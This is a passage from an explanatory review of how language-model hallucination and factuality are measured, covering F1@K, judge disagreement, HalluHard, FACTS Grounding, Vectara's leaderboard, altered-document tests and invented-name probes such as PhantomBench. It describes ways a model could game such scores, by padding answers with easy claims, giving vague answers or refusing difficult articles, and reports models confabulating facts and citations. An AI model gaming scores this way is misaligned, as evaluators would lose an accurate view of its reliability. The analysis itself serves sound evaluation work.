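| 20 supported claims, none false | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 64 supported claims, 16 false | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 64 supported claims, 64 false | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

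The flawless answer scores higher than the one with 16 false claims only if K is below 25. With K = 64, it scores lower than even the half-false answer. At that K, an answer with 64 supported claims could contain up to 140 false ones and still score slightly higher than an answer with 20 true claims and no errors, a ranking few readers would agree with.

F1@K encourages guessing until S reaches K and discourages it afterwards. While S is below K, an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The flawless answer, which scores 0.48, would therefore gain from any claim with more than a 24% chance. A penalty of about 0.3 points per error in a short-answer test would create the same incentive, and this is much weaker than the penalty of 1 in AA-Omniscience. Once S reaches K, an extra claim helps only if its chance of being supported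 is higher than the answer's current precision, which is 80% for the answer with 64 supported and 16 false claims.

K should ideally reflect how many facts a reader wants, perhaps three for a casual question and a hundred for a briefing. In practice, testers often derive it from the models' answers. *Only Say What You Know* sets K to the median number of supported claims across all models' responses in a subject area. Marinescu and colleagues use the median number of claims, supported or not, which ranged from 21 to 32 across their five datasets. Either way, a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. If a tester adds several models that give long answers, K rises and unchanged short answers score lower.

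A single K also suits some questions better than others. The public record may hold only a dozen facts about an obscure botanist, so no answer without padding could reach K = 64. A model could get closer by adding easy claims, such as that Leeds is in England, because every supported claim counts equally. It is safer to report precision and the number of supported claims alongside F1@K, and to show whether the ranking holds for other values of K.

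### How the judging method changes the score

Precision also depends heavily on who or what labels the claims. Marinescu and colleagues ran a useful test of this. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer 200 prompts drawn from 20 recent non-fiction books. They split each answer into claims once, 23 on average, and saved the evidence that they retrieved for each claim. Different methods then labelled the same claims using the same evidence, so "VeriScore" here means only its labelling instructions. FactVerify is another method of the same type. The figures are average precision:

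| Labelling method | Judging model | Wikipedia evidence | Google evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Granite 3.0 8B | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| VeriScore | Granite 3.0 8B | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| FactVerify | Granite 3.0 8B | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| FActScore | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| VeriScore | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| FactVerify | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.43 | 0.78 |

With Wikipedia as the source and Granite as the judge, the three methods' scores for the same answers range from 0.38 to 0.72. Changing the judge from Granite to Llama lowers VeriScore's score from 0.63 to 0.24. With Google results as the source, switching between the two judges makes little difference, and the three methods' scores are much closer together.

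The counts behind the averages explain most of this. With Llama as the judge and Wikipedia as the source, VeriScore labelled about 5 claims per answer supported, 17 undecided and almost none contradicted. With Google results, it labelled about 17 supported and 5 undecided. The low score of 0.24 thus came from Wikipedia's thin coverage of the contents of recent books, combined with a judge that followed strict instructions, and is hardly evidence that three-quarters of the claims were false. The FActScore prompt crudely avoids the problem by limiting the judge to "True or False?", so the judge cannot report that the evidence is insufficient.

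Nobody labelled the book answers by hand, so there is no way to tell which figure is closest to the truth. Marinescu and colleagues also used 157 biographies that ChatGPT had written for the FActScore study, and these do have human labels. Annotators in that study found 62% of the claims supported. With Llama judging the claims on Wikipedia evidence, FActScore gave 59% and VeriScore 38%.

FActScore's average is close partly because its errors cancel out. Its estimate for a single biography was off by 16 percentage points on average. FactReasoner, the method Marinescu and colleagues propose, gave an average of 60%, and its estimate for a single biography was off by 11 points on average. Two methods can therefore agree on a model's overall score while one is noticeably worse at finding false claims.

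VeriScore would leave a claim with conflicting evidence undecided, whereas FactReasoner combines the evidence into a probability that the claim is true. It starts by giving each claim a 50% probability of being true and each retrieved passage 99%. A language model then estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and the software uses all of these estimates to update the claim's probability. In one example, one passage supports a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9, so the claim has a 32% probability of being true. If a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 59% and FactReasoner counts the claim as supported.

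The version with the best results compares every claim with every passage retrieved for the whole answer, because a passage found for one claim is often relevant to another. For a biography with 31 claims and three passages for each, this could require nearly 2,900 comparisons, while a simpler method requires 31.

When Llama was the judge and used Google results instead of Wikipedia, every method's estimate for the biographies was too high, at 66–77%. Marinescu and colleagues blame noisier search results, which lead the judge to label unsupported claims as supported. The annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia, so some of the extra claims labelled as supported may also be true but missing from Wikipedia.

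### HalluHard and the checking of citations

LongFact is now too easy for strong models. According to Fan and colleagues, models in the GPT-5 family can get about 1% of claims wrong on it, even without web search. Their own test, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One asks whether a witness may testify that the defendant had planned to visit his mother in a distant city. Another asks for five Scala programming libraries that do a particular networking job. A second language model then plays the user and writes follow-up questions, so every conversation has three turns.

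The model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim. This avoids the problem with Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination, because outsiders can look up a citation but can't search the training data. For each claim, the judge checks that the cited work exists as described and supports the claim. A failure on either point counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim fails.

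To catch errors like this, the judge has to read more than snippets. It runs up to five rounds of search, opens web pages and PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. On the postgraduates' 120 claims, it agreed with the human labels on whether a claim was supported 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The difference is about seven claims, all from research questions, so it is only modest evidence that the new judge is better.

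To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three fields and checked five claims per response. Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge checks them for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist. A response containing even one of these counts as a hallucination. The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

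| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but the gains were very uneven. Nearly all of Claude's improvement came in research papers and medical guidelines. Claude's rate in programming and GPT-5.2's rate in law rose slightly. The average is also odd because it combines a share of claims in three fields with a share of whole responses in the fourth. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

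Search was best at preventing invented references. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, which probably explains part of the gap in unsupported claims. A model can therefore lower its rate of unsupported claims by citing sources that are easier to read, even if a specialist would prefer the papers.

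These rates can be higher or lower than the share of statements that are false. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, and a model without search has to recall both the fact and its source. The judge extracts only claims that come with a reference, so it may not check a false statement without one.

The test also has no equivalent of recall, so a model that sticks to safe, uninformative claims would get a low rate. Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims per response keeps the comparison fair between models that write a lot and models that write little. This does give long and short responses similar weight, but it doesn't correct for how informative the claims are.

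Hallucination rates changed over the follow-up questions, so testing only the first answer would miss these effects. In the fields that require citations, rates rose in later turns, apparently because models build on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell as the conversation moved from a broad request to a narrow one, such as fixing one function.

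### Claim-level tests at OpenAI

AI companies can also test on the questions that their users really ask. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5, reports three figures for each model:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
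| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column, correct claims per response, can be used in place of recall and doesn't require choosing a K. GPT-5 Main had a lower error rate than GPT-4o but also made about one fewer correct claim per response. The drop was smaller for GPT-5 Thinking, which made half a correct claim fewer than o3 and had an error rate about a third as high.

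The share of responses with a major error is closer to what a user experiences, since one serious mistake can spoil an answer. It can't be calculated from the share of incorrect claims. If OpenAI pooled the claims from all responses, GPT-5 Thinking made about one incorrect claim for every three responses. Only about one response in twenty had a major error, so most of the incorrect claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

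OpenAI reported the same two error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking, using a grading model with web access and prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. The second rate is higher largely because each response contains many claims. Every response with a major error contains at least one incorrect claim, so responses must have averaged at least seven claims for both figures to be correct.

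Figures from different launches are not comparable, even for the same model. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of incorrect claims fell from 4.5% in the earlier chart to 1.1% in the GPT-5.2 results, but the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the definition of a major error between the two tests. Comparing models within one set of results is more informative.

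OpenAI's result differs even more from HalluHard's. With search turned on, between 36% and 53% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims failed in HalluHard's three citation fields, compared with 0.8% in OpenAI's test. HalluHard's questions are much harder, and a claim fails there unless a citation supports it, while OpenAI counts incorrect claims. OpenAI's figure is probably the better guide to everyday use, and HalluHard's to whether a lawyer or researcher can rely on the model's citations. Outsiders can rerun HalluHard, but only OpenAI can test on its users' conversations.

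Companies can also change published figures after a launch. OpenAI posted its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and then altered several of the benchmark results in it, as Forlini (2026) reported the next day in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists revisions to other sections on 9 September. Anyone who quotes a company's error rate should therefore give the date of the version it came from, along with the grader and the type of prompts.

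## Checking an answer against a document the model was given

Someone who asks a model to summarise a contract or a patient's notes usually wants to know whether the summary keeps to the text. The document is therefore the standard, and a claim fails if it contradicts the document or adds something the document doesn't contain, even if the addition is true.

Suppose a model has to summarise this source: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. Its builders made it for a world's fair. It has three levels for visitors. Painters repaint it about every seven years." The model writes the four sentences below.

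| Summary | Compared with the source | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 for a world's fair. | Supported | True |
| It has two levels for visitors. | Contradicted | False |
| It was the world's tallest structure until 1930. | Not supported | True |
| Painters repaint it about every seven years. | Supported | True |

The summary scores 50% for faithfulness and 75% for factuality. The second sentence miscopies a number from the prompt and the third recalls a real fact, so neither of the two faithfulness failures is a confabulation. A faithfulness score therefore measures something broader than invention, but the tester can calculate it without checking whether the summary's claims are true.

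### From word overlap to language-model judges

The oldest automatic methods count shared words. ROUGE-L and SacreBLEU compare a response with a reference answer, while Knowledge-F1 compares it with the source. These methods take little compute but can easily give misleading scores. "It has two levels for visitors" shares five of its six words with the source sentence it contradicts, while "The public can visit three floors" is faithful but shares only the word "three". BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so it can match "floors" with "levels". But it probably also treats "two" and "three" as similar, so it may still give the contradictory sentence a high score.

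Entailment models predict whether the source implies a sentence. Developers train them on pairs of texts labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Such a model should accept the sentence about public access to three floors and reject the one about two levels. A method called Q² adds an intermediate step by turning the response into questions, such as "How many levels does the tower have for visitors?" It then looks for the answers in the source and compares them with the response.

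Long documents are difficult for models that check answers. A model can show that a claim is supported by finding a single passage, but it must cover the whole document to show that a claim is unsupported. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, note that specialised classifiers either accept only short texts or can't do the reasoning that some claims require.

A language-model judge can read a much longer document, along with the response and written instructions. One prompt that Jacovi and colleagues tested includes an example with the source "Apples are red fruits. Bananas are yellow fruits." In the sample response, "Apples are red" is supported, "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. The prompt also tells the judge not to use world knowledge unless it is "truly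 trivial". Without that rule, a judge might rely on the history of the Eiffel Tower from its training data instead of the document, and accept the sentence about the tallest structure.

### How well the methods agree with people and each other

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested six sets of metrics on four datasets and 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, came with human labels for existing responses. The 37 models generated new responses for the other two, so the comparison with human labels did not include their output. The table shows how well six methods matched the human labels on five subsets of Begin and HaluEval. A score of 1 is perfect, and chance is roughly 0.5.

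| Method | Type | Average | Range across subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Language-model judge | 0.74 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Ensemble | Combination of the other five | 0.72 | 0.42–0.96 |
| Q² | Questions and entailment | 0.68 | 0.54–0.82 |
| Critic | Entailment model trained on dialogue | 0.67 | 0.49–0.83 |
| Knowledge-BERTScore | Similarity of meaning to the source | 0.65 | 0.43–0.83 |
| UniEval consistency | Trained evaluator | 0.50 | 0.36–0.65 |

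GPT-4 had the best average and was the only method that stayed well above chance on every subset. Its lead over the ensemble means little, because Kulkarni and colleagues scored GPT-4 and Critic with one statistic and the other four methods with another. Critic did well on the three Begin subsets, which resemble its training data, but transferred poorly to HaluEval, scoring about 0.5 on both parts.

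The methods also agreed only weakly with each other. On Begin, UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's judgments. High agreement was sometimes misleading. On two Begin subsets, UniEval and Knowledge-BERTScore were right about the same responses more than 80% of the time, but only because both labelled every response a hallucination and most of the responses were hallucinations.

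Such disagreements between metrics can change whether a study finds that a model hallucinates rarely or often. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. GPT-4 and Critic scored these responses well because they contained no false claims, while Knowledge-BERTScore scored them badly because they had little in common with the source.

The study did not cover summaries, which seem to be harder to judge than short answers. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of a set of reference answers and dialogue summaries, in four languages, then asked models whether the error was a swapped name, a changed relation or an added statement. The models did better on answers than on summaries, and better in English than in Hindi. The test uses the reference summary as its standard, not the dialogue, so an added statement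 would count as a hallucination even if the dialogue supported it.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding is a test from Google with 1,719 prompts, half of them private. Each prompt has a document from the web, a request that needs a fairly long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail, and average about 2,500 tokens, though they can be as long as 32,000. In one prompt, a user asks how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for the people who do the job now. The test excludes requests that require creative writing, expert knowledge or mathematics.

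A response passes only if every claim in it is supported by the prompt or needs no support. Language models judge the responses, and their verdicts can differ. In the first version, GPT-4o passed 50% of the public-set responses from OpenAI's o1-preview, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69% of the same responses. Jacovi and colleagues also found that judges rated their own output 3.23% higher on average than that of other models, and averaged three judges' scores to limit this bias.

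Version 2, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes, keeps the prompts but uses two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Google compared them with human labels on 320 responses. The published figures imply that people found 252 of these grounded and 68 ungrounded, which gives the following counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught, out of 68 | Grounded responses wrongly failed, out of 252 | Agreement with people | Kappa |
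|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% | 0.32 |
| A judge that passes everything | 0 | 0 | 79% | 0 |

Both judges agree with people less often than a judge that passed every response would. They are still more useful, as their kappa indicates, because they catch some ungrounded responses. But a kappa of about 0.3 is low, far below the 0.89 that Smith and colleagues reported for the software that checked scholarly references. Google chose the two judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on grounded and ungrounded responses equally, so that the more common grounded responses would not dominate the score.

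These error rates strongly affect the final scores. If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on every model's responses, a flawless model would score about 78%, and a model whose every response contained an unsupported claim would score about 42%. The real rates must vary between models, because two models score below 42%. Even so, a model that scores in the mid-70s may be much closer to flawless than its score suggests.

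A model could pass easily by writing something too vague to be wrong. One request is to explain why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and an evasive response is that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The judges therefore also decide whether each response properly addresses the request, and a response that doesn't is counted as inaccurate. In the first version, this rule lowered scores by 1–5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

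In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* gave results for 15 models. The table compares some of these results with scores on FACTS Parametric, the leaderboard's closed-book test.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 31% |
| o3 | 36% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on closed-book questions but lower on grounding, which measures how faithfully answers keep to a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 matched GPT-5 on closed-book questions but scored about half as much on grounding. Recalling facts and keeping to a document are evidently different abilities, although some of the differences in scores may come from the judges. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

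### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard based only on summaries. It launched the current version in late 2025 with more than 7,700 private articles, up from 1,000. The articles range from news stories to technical manuals and, like the FACTS documents, are up to 32,000 tokens long. Vectara prompts each model to write a concise summary that uses only the passage and is no more than a fifth of its length.

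HHEM, Vectara's own detection model, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, among the models that answered at least 95% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for long articles and for complex ones.

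Vectara handles evasive answers differently from Google. The prompt gives the model a fixed sentence to use if it can't summarise the text, and these refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate. A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised. The 95% cutoff limits this effect but does not remove it. If Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had refused 5% of the articles and would have hallucinated on all of them, counting them would raise its rate from 3.3% to about 8%, which is still well below Gemini 3 Pro's.

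Vague summaries are a bigger problem. Vectara's procedure doesn't check whether a summary covers the main points, so the sentence about a company that "faced challenges" could pass. Longer summaries are also more likely to fail, because each extra claim could be unsupported. If 1% of a model's claims were unsupported, about 5% of its five-claim summaries would contain an error, compared with 14% of its fifteen-claim summaries. Length alone could therefore produce a difference as large as the one between the two Gemini models, even if the same share of their claims were unsupported. Vectara reports the average length of each model's summaries, and readers should compare those lengths before they compare the rates. Length affects FACTS Grounding in the same way, since one unsupported claim fails a response there too.

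The version of the judge also matters. Vectara compared its commercial HHEM-2.3 with the free HHEM-2.1-Open on summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset with human labels. The commercial version caught at least 76% of the hallucinated summaries and the free one no more than 38%, whatever the length of the source. Vectara sells the better version, so it has an interest in this result. But if the difference is real, anyone who tries to reproduce the leaderboard with the free model will get rates that are much too low.

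### Altered documents

Neither leaderboard can show whether a model used the document. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that their documents come from the web and may be in the models' training data. A model that remembers the information in a document can pass by answering from memory.

Testers can check whether an answer came from the document or from the model's memory by changing a fact in the document. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre et al., 2021) introduced a widely used form of this test, called entity substitution. It replaces the answer to a question, wherever it appears in a passage, with another name or value. If the model gives the new answer, it followed the passage, and if it gives the original one, it relied on memory. Unlike a false premise in a question, the false information is in a text that the user may want the model to follow.

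Zhou and colleagues used passages from the ClashEval benchmark in which the answer had been changed by different amounts. One question is which year's census recorded 35 people in the Iranian village of Lukhi. The right answer is 2006, but one altered passage has 1966, which is plausible, and another has 2106, which is impossible. The table shows how often four models gave the true answer when the prompt included a few worked examples. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

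| Model | True passage | Memory alone | Altered passage | Remembered answers kept, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 32% | 9% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 48% | 16% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 50% | 42% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 48% | 43% | 90% |

These results show why a tester must check which questions a model can answer from memory before altering the document. Without that check, the error rate combines cases where the model gave up a correct answer with cases where it had none to begin with. GPT-4o was wrong on 58% of the altered passages, but it could answer only half of the questions from memory. If all its correct answers on the altered passages came from that half, it kept 85% of the answers it remembered despite the false passages. Claude 3.5 Haiku remembered almost as many answers but lost at least about two-thirds of them.

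Repeated sampling is one way to check whether a model already knows a fact. Zhou and colleagues found a substitute that takes less computation, which is the probability the model assigns to a single greedy answer. In all five models they examined, when this probability was at least 90%, the fact was in their "highly known" category more than 88% of the time. The probability is less useful for finding facts a model does not know, since a low value can also mean that the model recalls the fact unreliably.

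Whether a model should follow the altered page depends on what the test is for. Zhou and colleagues measure factuality, so by their measure 1966 is an error. FaithEval, a benchmark from 2024, includes passages that support false claims and gives credit for answers that follow those passages. Jacovi and colleagues likewise bar the model in their test from using outside knowledge, even if that knowledge conflicts with the document.

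Scoring the ClashEval answers for faithfulness to the passage would probably reverse the ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst model on altered passages, may have followed as many as 91% of them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed at most 57%. These are upper limits because some wrong answers may have matched neither the passage nor the truth. Readers therefore can't easily interpret a published result unless they know which answer counted as correct.

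The wording of the request should determine which answer is right, as with the travel leaflet that named Sydney as Australia's capital. If someone wants to know when the census took place, the most helpful response would probably say that the passage gives 2106 and that this can't be correct. A grader that accepts only "2006" would mark this response wrong, and one that accepts only "2106" might too.

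A tester also needs results on unaltered passages, because a model that ignored every document would never be misled by a false one. Zhou and colleagues tried a method in which one copy of a model argues for the answer in the passage, another argues for the answer from memory, and a third decides between them. After one round of debate, GPT-4o's accuracy on altered passages rose from 42% to 57%, but its accuracy on unaltered passages fell from almost perfect to 70%.

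## Asking about things that do not exist, and asking questions with false premises

A tester can also change one detail in the question, without supplying a document. For example, the tester can take a question about what a protein does and replace the protein's name with an invented one. No facts exist about the invented protein, so any specific information in the answer is a confabulation, and nobody has to write an answer key. Such an answer can't come from failing to recall a stored fact, as a wrong answer to an ordinary question can.

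### Pairing real names with invented ones

Ardoin and colleagues asked Llama 3 about the non-existent Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder and wrote prompts about many other real and invented things. The table shows how the model answered two pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ only in the name.

| Request | Name | Llama 3's answer, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the primary function of a protein | Granzyme B (real) | An enzyme that helps to trigger the death of infected or damaged cells |
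| Describe the primary function of a protein | Catalophorin (invented) | A protein that helps the ribosome to interact with messenger RNA |
| Give a short definition of an English word | Law (real) | A set of rules that an authority establishes to regulate behaviour |
| Give a short definition of an English word | Plimble (invented) | A rare or obsolete word for making a soft, muffled sound |

A reader who did not recognise the names would have no way of telling which answers to distrust.

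The full set has 1,510 prompts in eight categories: English words, French words, proteins, celebrities, airports, medicine, law and culture. Each category has a balanced mix of real and invented names. The researchers used language models to help invent names, and searched for those names on DuckDuckGo to make sure no major results appeared. They phrased the questions as an ordinary user might, whereas some earlier studies had inserted text into the model's side of the conversation to steer its answer. They used a language model to grade the responses, and its grades were 95% accurate against human labels.

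Only five of the categories ask the same question about every name. In medicine, law and culture, the questions also vary. For example, one culture question asks who painted the real *Birth of Venus*, while another asks how an invented film redefined science fiction in the 1970s. If a model responds differently to these, the cause could be the question rather than the name.

A model can also respond to an invented name with real information about something else. Llama 3's description of the invented "Chlorokinase" fits a real enzyme, RuBisCO, which captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis. When asked for a synonym of the French non-word "petiton", the model gave one for *pétition*, apparently treating the non-word as a misspelling. That answer is closer to a silent correction than to a confabulation, and a grader needs a rule for such cases.

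### A signal before the first word

Ardoin and colleagues also examined Llama 3 8B's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. They recorded the activations of layer 14 just before the model produced the first token of its answer, and compressed each recording to two numbers. Using these, they trained a simple classifier to tell prompts about real names from prompts about invented ones, then tested it on other categories.

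A classifier trained only on celebrities correctly classified 96% of the prompts in the other seven categories. Training on proteins, culture or law gave 90–95%, training on English words gave 89%, and training on French words gave 84%. Training on airports gave only 74%, and training on medicine gave 51%, which is no better than chance. Classifiers trained on every category but the one being tested correctly classified 94.5% of the airport prompts and 92.5% of the medical ones. The signal is therefore present in both categories, but training on either one alone does not isolate it well.

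The medical exception seems to be specific to Llama 3. In two Qwen2.5 models, training on medical prompts gave 92% and 94%, while airport prompts again gave weak results, 68% and 57%. Part of the reason may be that the airport question is about daily passenger numbers. Llama 3 estimated over 400,000 for Dubai, when the true number is roughly 250,000. If the model has to guess about real airports too, the two groups of prompts will be harder to separate.

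As a control, the researchers trained the classifier on prompts that mention a name but require no knowledge of its bearer. When the prompts asked for the last letter of a name, or whether it rhymes with another word, the classifier's accuracy on the other categories was 46–58%, compared with 84–95% for prompts that did require knowledge. The classifier therefore isn't just detecting that a name is unfamiliar. But the control is imperfect, because accuracy was 67–71% for prompts that asked the model to write the name backwards.

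These results show that the model's internal state differs when it has to retrieve facts about an unfamiliar name, but not that this state predicts confabulation, because the classifier's labels record whether the name was invented and not what the model wrote. For example, Llama 3 correctly rejected the invented film, but the prompt is still in the confabulation group. The researchers also added the direction extracted from celebrity prompts to the activations, which reduced confabulation in the other categories and, at moderate strengths, left answers about real names largely unaffected.

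### PhantomBench step by step

Writing invented names by hand limits the size of a test, and a fixed list can leak into training data. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) generates the names automatically by recombining parts of real ones. The real names come from 17 collections, which cover medical, scientific and legal terms as well as named things such as festivals, elections and battles.

Their software makes a new term by joining parts of two real words and putting the result into a real term. For example, it joins parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then substitutes that for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". It makes a new named entity by combining a common pattern, such as "Battle for", with a rarer word from the same collection, such as "Wagner".

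The software then searches Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, for each name in four capitalizations and discards any name it finds. This removed 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates, or 28%. After thinning out overused patterns, Jung and Gonen had 62,411 names, made up of 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities.

Each name goes into several prompts. Some ask whether the thing exists, as in "Is there anything called 'X'?" Others assume it exists and ask what it means, when it began or where it happened. For some terms, further prompts ask about the word's origin, its uses and related ideas.

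Finally, Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether each response abstains. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that do not abstain. Since no correct answer exists, this rate equals both errors per question and errors per miss, while errors per attempt would always be 100%. Jung and Gonen compared the judge with four people on 120 responses, and its labels agreed with the group's at least as well as any one person's did.

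Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six of them on the full set. These six are fairly small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Their average hallucination rate was 16.2% on prompts about whether something existed and 33.4% on prompts about what it meant. Their overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Excluding Gemma lowers both averages, but the rate still roughly doubles between the two kinds of prompt, from 10% to 23%.

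Other models, including the newest, received a subset of 2,260 names. The table gives each model's average over terms and entities.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8% | 36% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 28% | 9% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 39% | 24% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 58% | 56% | 77% |
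| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 17% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 87% | 73% | 85% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, almost never confirmed that invented things existed, but it supplied a place for 77% of them. A model can evidently answer correctly when asked whether something exists and still go along with a question that assumes it does. A tester who asked only whether things exist would greatly overestimate how well the model handles ordinary questions.

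Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash in seven of the eight combinations of question and name type. Llama 3.3 70B gave a meaning for 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on a specialist field had mixed results. SaulLM, a legal model, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it came from. MedGemma, a medical model, hallucinated much less often than its general counterpart (47% against 90%).

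The effect of more reasoning is hard to judge. GPT-OSS 20B had lower rates at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, but at medium it often ran out of space before it answered. It completed only 25% of the questions about where a term came from. The published rates leave out the unfinished responses, and the questions it finished may not be typical of the rest.

### Unattested names and reasonable guesses

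A name absent from a large collection of documents may still belong to something real. Dolma stops in 2023, so it misses anything named since. Of the names Jung and Gonen rejected, 3,402 appeared in Dolma exactly once, which suggests that some names with no matches are in use elsewhere.

They ran two further checks on the 2,260-name subset. Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search flagged 104 names (4.6%) as existing, and 156 names (6.9%) had a variant in Dolma that might mean the same thing, such as "vibration coefficients" for "vibratory coefficients". The two groups may overlap. Removing either group changed each hallucination rate by at most 1.7 points, so names of real things included by mistake can't explain the main results.

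Compound terms are harder to handle because a phrase can make sense even if nobody has used it before. One of the generated terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader could reasonably take the phrase to mean a skin reaction to the drug. If a response breaks the term down and offers a possible meaning, the judge counts it as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty, but as a hallucination if it presents the guess as an established definition.

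This rule seems right for a test of confabulation, since the user needs to know that the model has inferred the meaning. But it also counts some unhedged interpretations as failures on meaning questions, and these are less serious than invented facts. The results fit this explanation. Gemini 3.5 Flash supplied a meaning for 37% of invented terms but a date, which can't be inferred from the parts of a term, for only 7%. The difference was smaller for entities (19% and 11%), whose names suggest less about what they are.

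Date questions have the opposite weakness. A response that a term "is not something that was released at a certain point" treats the term as real but counts as an abstention because it gives no date. Since the rate for meaning may overstate invention and the rate for dates may understate it, reporting both is safer than reporting only their average.

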